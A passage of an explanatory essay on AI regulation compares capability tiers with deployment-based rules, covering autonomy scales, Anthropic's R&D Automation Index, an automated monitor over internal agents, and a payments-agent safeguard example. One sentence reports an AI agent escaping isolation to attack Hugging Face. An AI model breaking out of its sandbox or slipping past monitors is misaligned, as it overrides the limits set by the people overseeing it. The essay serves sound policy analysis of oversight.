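Their profiles still use graded levels. They adapted the autonomy scale from the SAE levels for cars, and its lowest level is a system that can act only as the person or system in charge of it dictates. They argue for levels rather than a single overall label because, without gradations, regulators would apply the same standards to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones and leave dangerous gaps. Because they define autonomy as a capacity, a regulator would still need a separate record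 of what the agent is allowed to do without approval.

### Following a system as it changes

A profile can go out of date as easily as a tier. Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Towards Adaptive Categories* that regulators should keep measuring a system after classifying it. They object that static categories ignore context, since the same language model can summarise articles or help doctors make decisions. Developers also update their models, and a recommendation system that retrains on new data can become riskier without crossing any formal boundary. When several agents negotiate, no single agent's level describes who is deciding.

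The first objection applies to classifying models, and a regulator could answer it by classifying uses instead. Their lending example is harder to answer because the algorithms' role changed while the model and its official use stayed the same. Lenders introduced credit-scoring algorithms as "decision-support tools", but human reviewers increasingly deferred to them until the algorithms were in effect making the decisions.

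Engin and Hand call their alternative "dimensional governance". It tracks who makes the decisions, how independently the system operates, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Regulators would measure a system on each of these dimensions, set thresholds, and adjust them as evidence accumulated. One of their examples is an AI system for dispatching emergency services. At first, people make most of the decisions and responsibility is clear. As the city relies on the system more, the system acts more independently in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. A regulator who tracked these changes could step in before the system crossed a threshold.

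Engin and Hand keep categories for making decisions. Doctors measure body mass index on a continuous scale but still use 25 and 30 as the cut-offs for "overweight" and "obese", and lenders tighten or relax their cut-offs as the economy changes. Engin and Hand also warn that changing thresholds too often would create uncertainty and confusion. OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU all provide for revising their thresholds, so the two disagree with the defenders of tiers less than it first appears. They add regular measurement between revisions.

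A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, so it can check whether its cut-off was right, but it is much less clear how to measure who really makes a decision. Suppose loan officers overrule an advisory program in 20% of cases in January and 2% in December. They may have stopped checking its advice, or the advice may have improved. The lender could find out by planting 20 bad recommendations in each month. If the officers caught 18 in January and five in December, their oversight had weakened, even if the program was still officially advisory.

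### How much of the work AI leads

Another approach is to measure how much of an organisation's work AI already does. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed doing this for AI research. O\*NET is the standard American database of jobs and their tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to track research at an AI company. Epoch listed more than 60 narrower tasks, such as monitoring a training run and catching problems, and grouped them into six categories. It split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. It then rated how much current AI systems automate each task.

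| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, as with looking things up or polishing text |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
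| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic used this scale for the R&D Automation Index it published in September 2026, which gives the share of work at each level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5.

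The cut-off at level 4 makes the rise from under 1% to 26% look more sudden than it was. If the degree of automation is normally distributed across tasks and the levels are evenly spaced, the two August figures imply a standard deviation of about half a level, and going from 1% to 26% requires the average to rise by only about 0.9 of a level. Steady progress over those six months could have produced that rise.

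Other measures of automation at Anthropic give very different figures. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Claude can write nearly all the code while leading much less of the work, because an engineer can still decide what to build and reject Claude's first attempts.

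The index also does not show how much faster research is going. If the 26% referred to working time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the work it does not lead could account for some of the gap between that figure and METR's estimate of 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

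The tasks that Claude leads may also matter less than the others. In the statement ETV Bharat quotes, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An index that gave those contributions more weight might be well below 26%.

The biggest weakness is that Anthropic rated itself, using its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The difference between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely people directed the work, which Slack messages may not show. Anthropic also has reasons to want both a low figure, which might reassure regulators, and a high one, which would fit its filing for investors, where it presents its internal use of Claude as "continuously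 accelerating our pace of development".

Automatic records could provide a partial check. In a separate study of coding sessions, Anthropic had a model read the transcripts and label what each session was for, then compared the labels with recorded activity. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. This confirms what happened in a session, but not who led it. Counting how often people redirected Claude or rejected its work would test the index more directly.

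Outsiders could also repeat the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. But the public may still see little of what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

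Anthropic published figures on supervision alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it was carried out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 that month. Like the loan officers' 2%, this rate is ambiguous, because it could mean the agents behaved well or the monitor missed a lot.

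### One coding agent in three deployments

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, offers a more direct way to derive safeguards from a deployment. It defines each level of autonomy by which tools an agent may use to read information, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it cannot bypass. It also separates permission to propose a change from permission to make it.

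Suppose a payments company uses one coding agent in three ways. The model and its abilities are the same each time.

| | Private drafts | Reviewed changes | Unreviewed changes to live payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the code, with no network connection | The shared code, to which it can propose changes | The live payment system |
| Review | A programmer reads any draft she wants to use | An engineer must approve every change | Automated tests only |
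| Undoing a mistake | Delete the draft | Reject the change, or restore the old code | Restore the old code, though the money may be gone |
| Main safeguards | Isolation, and no passwords or customer data | Enough time for reviewers, and tests before release | Narrow permissions, payment limits, gradual release and an automatic shut-off |

Suppose also that the agent makes a serious error in one change out of 200, and that each such error misdirects 6,000 payments before anyone notices if it reaches the live system. In 1,000 changes, the agent makes five such errors. If the changes remain private drafts, the errors misdirect no payments. If the company releases every change without review, they misdirect 5 × 6,000 = 30,000 payments. If engineers review the changes first and catch four of the five errors, the remaining error misdirects 6,000.

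The company could instead skip the review and try each change on 1% of payments first. If every error showed up during the trial, the five errors would misdirect only 5 × 60 = 300 payments. In this example, gradual release protects customers better than human review, and knowing the agent's capability tier would not have helped the company discover this.

The result depends on errors showing up quickly. A change that introduced a security flaw for a thief to find months later would pass the trial, and only a careful reviewer might catch it. Restoring the old code also does not recover money already sent. If the company held large payments for a few hours, it could reverse them as well as the code.

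Review becomes less reliable when there is more to review. Rai reports that in the three months to September 2026, the average daily volume of code per engineer at Anthropic was more than 45 times its 2024 level. An engineer who used to spend ten minutes reviewing each change would have about 13 seconds for each if the number of changes grew 45-fold and her total review time stayed the same. Anthropic also uses Claude to review code, which saves time but makes the check less independent.

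Bilal and colleagues find that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that look things up and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change live systems. The third deployment is therefore likely to have the least evidence, even though it needs the most.

Capability still matters in all three. Private drafts are harmless only if the agent stays inside its isolated environment, and an agent skilled enough at hacking might get out, as OpenAI's did when it attacked Hugging Face. A company using a model with Critical cyber capability for private drafts would need much stronger isolation than one using a weaker model.

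### The costs of task-based rules

Assessing each deployment takes far more data than assigning one tier to a model. To be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 1,000 contains a serious error, a company needs about 3,000 changes in a row without a serious error. For ten deployments with different tools and reviewers, it might need 30,000, and it would have to repeat some of the testing after a major update. Good ability profiles could reduce the testing by predicting how the model will do on new tasks, but they do not predict how attentive the reviewers will be.

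These rules are also harder to enforce. Training compute stays the same however customers use a model, but a customer can switch off human approval without telling the developer or the regulator. Use also varies between products. Anthropic found in its January 2026 Economic Index that automated use dominates when businesses connect Claude to their own software, while people work with Claude in just over half of chats in its app. A regulator would need records from customers as well as the developer to check every deployment. Financial regulators already inspect payment companies, but many other users of AI have no such supervisor. A crude tier may therefore protect people better than a more precise rule if officials can enforce only the tier.

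Companies could also manipulate the measures. Suppose a department has ten tasks and AI leads two of them, or 20%. If the company divides each of those two tasks into three, AI leads six out of 14, or 43%, although the work is the same. A company that wanted a lower figure could add approval steps and describe the work as collaboration. A task list maintained by an outside body such as Epoch would prevent companies from splitting tasks to change the figure. But Epoch acknowledges that AI systems may come to do research in ways that do not resemble human work, so the list would have to change, and companies could lobby over each revision.

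The hardest case is a general-purpose model whose uses nobody knows yet. When a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no particular deployment to assess, and criminals will not register their deployments. Limiting a model's access to other systems also does little against some dangers. A model needs no connection to a live system to explain how to make a biological weapon. For such dangers, the developer has to assume that someone will try the worst plausible use, and has to test whether the model could help.
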